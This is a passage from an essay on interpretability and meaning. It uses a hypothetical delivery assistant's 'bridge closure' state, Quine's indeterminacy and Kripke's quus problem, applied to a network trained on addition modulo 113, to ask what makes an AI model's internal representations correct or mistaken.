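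The delivery company's researchers could try the same thing with the bridge sentence. Suppose they find a state that seems to represent the closure of the north bridge, and they change it to represent the south bridge instead. If the assistant's answers, map reading and choice of route all switch together, they probably have a common cause. This would help explain why the dispositions go together, which observing them could not do. If only the answers switch, the route may depend on other circuitry. If nothing changes, the result would be harder to interpret, because backup mechanisms sometimes take over when researchers suppress a part. Success would not rule out Quine's alternative that the state represents undetached bridge parts, since both labels predict the same changes.

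### What counts as a mistake

Given 68 and 57, the small network answers 12, which is correct for addition modulo 113 (125 − 113 = 12) but wrong for ordinary addition. The description of the circles predicts this answer either way, but it doesn't establish which task the network is supposed to be doing. Kripke raised this difficulty using quus and machines that break down.

Beckmann and Queloz mention two replies. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can assess the model's use of a concept as correct or incorrect. Dimitri Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue instead that training gives inner states a function, much as natural selection gives a heart its function. Training strengthens a state because it helps the model predict well, so a state that has come to represent the Golden Gate Bridge is in error when it responds to another bridge.

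Nanda and colleagues trained this network to give remainders, which explains why 12 isn't a wrong answer to 68 + 57. But this standard of correctness comes from the network's history and what its makers counted as right, not from the mechanism alone. Part of Kripke's problem also remains, because the training pairs were only 30 per cent of the total and so also fit many functions that differ from addition modulo 113 on the other pairs. The circuit's simplicity explains why the network gives the remainder for those pairs too, but not why the remainder is the correct answer.

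The same holds for an assistant with a general circuit for dates that always counts Friday as part of "until Friday". Researchers could describe the circuit completely and predict every answer it would give. They would still have to ask the dispatcher when the bridge opens to find out whether the assistant has misunderstood him.
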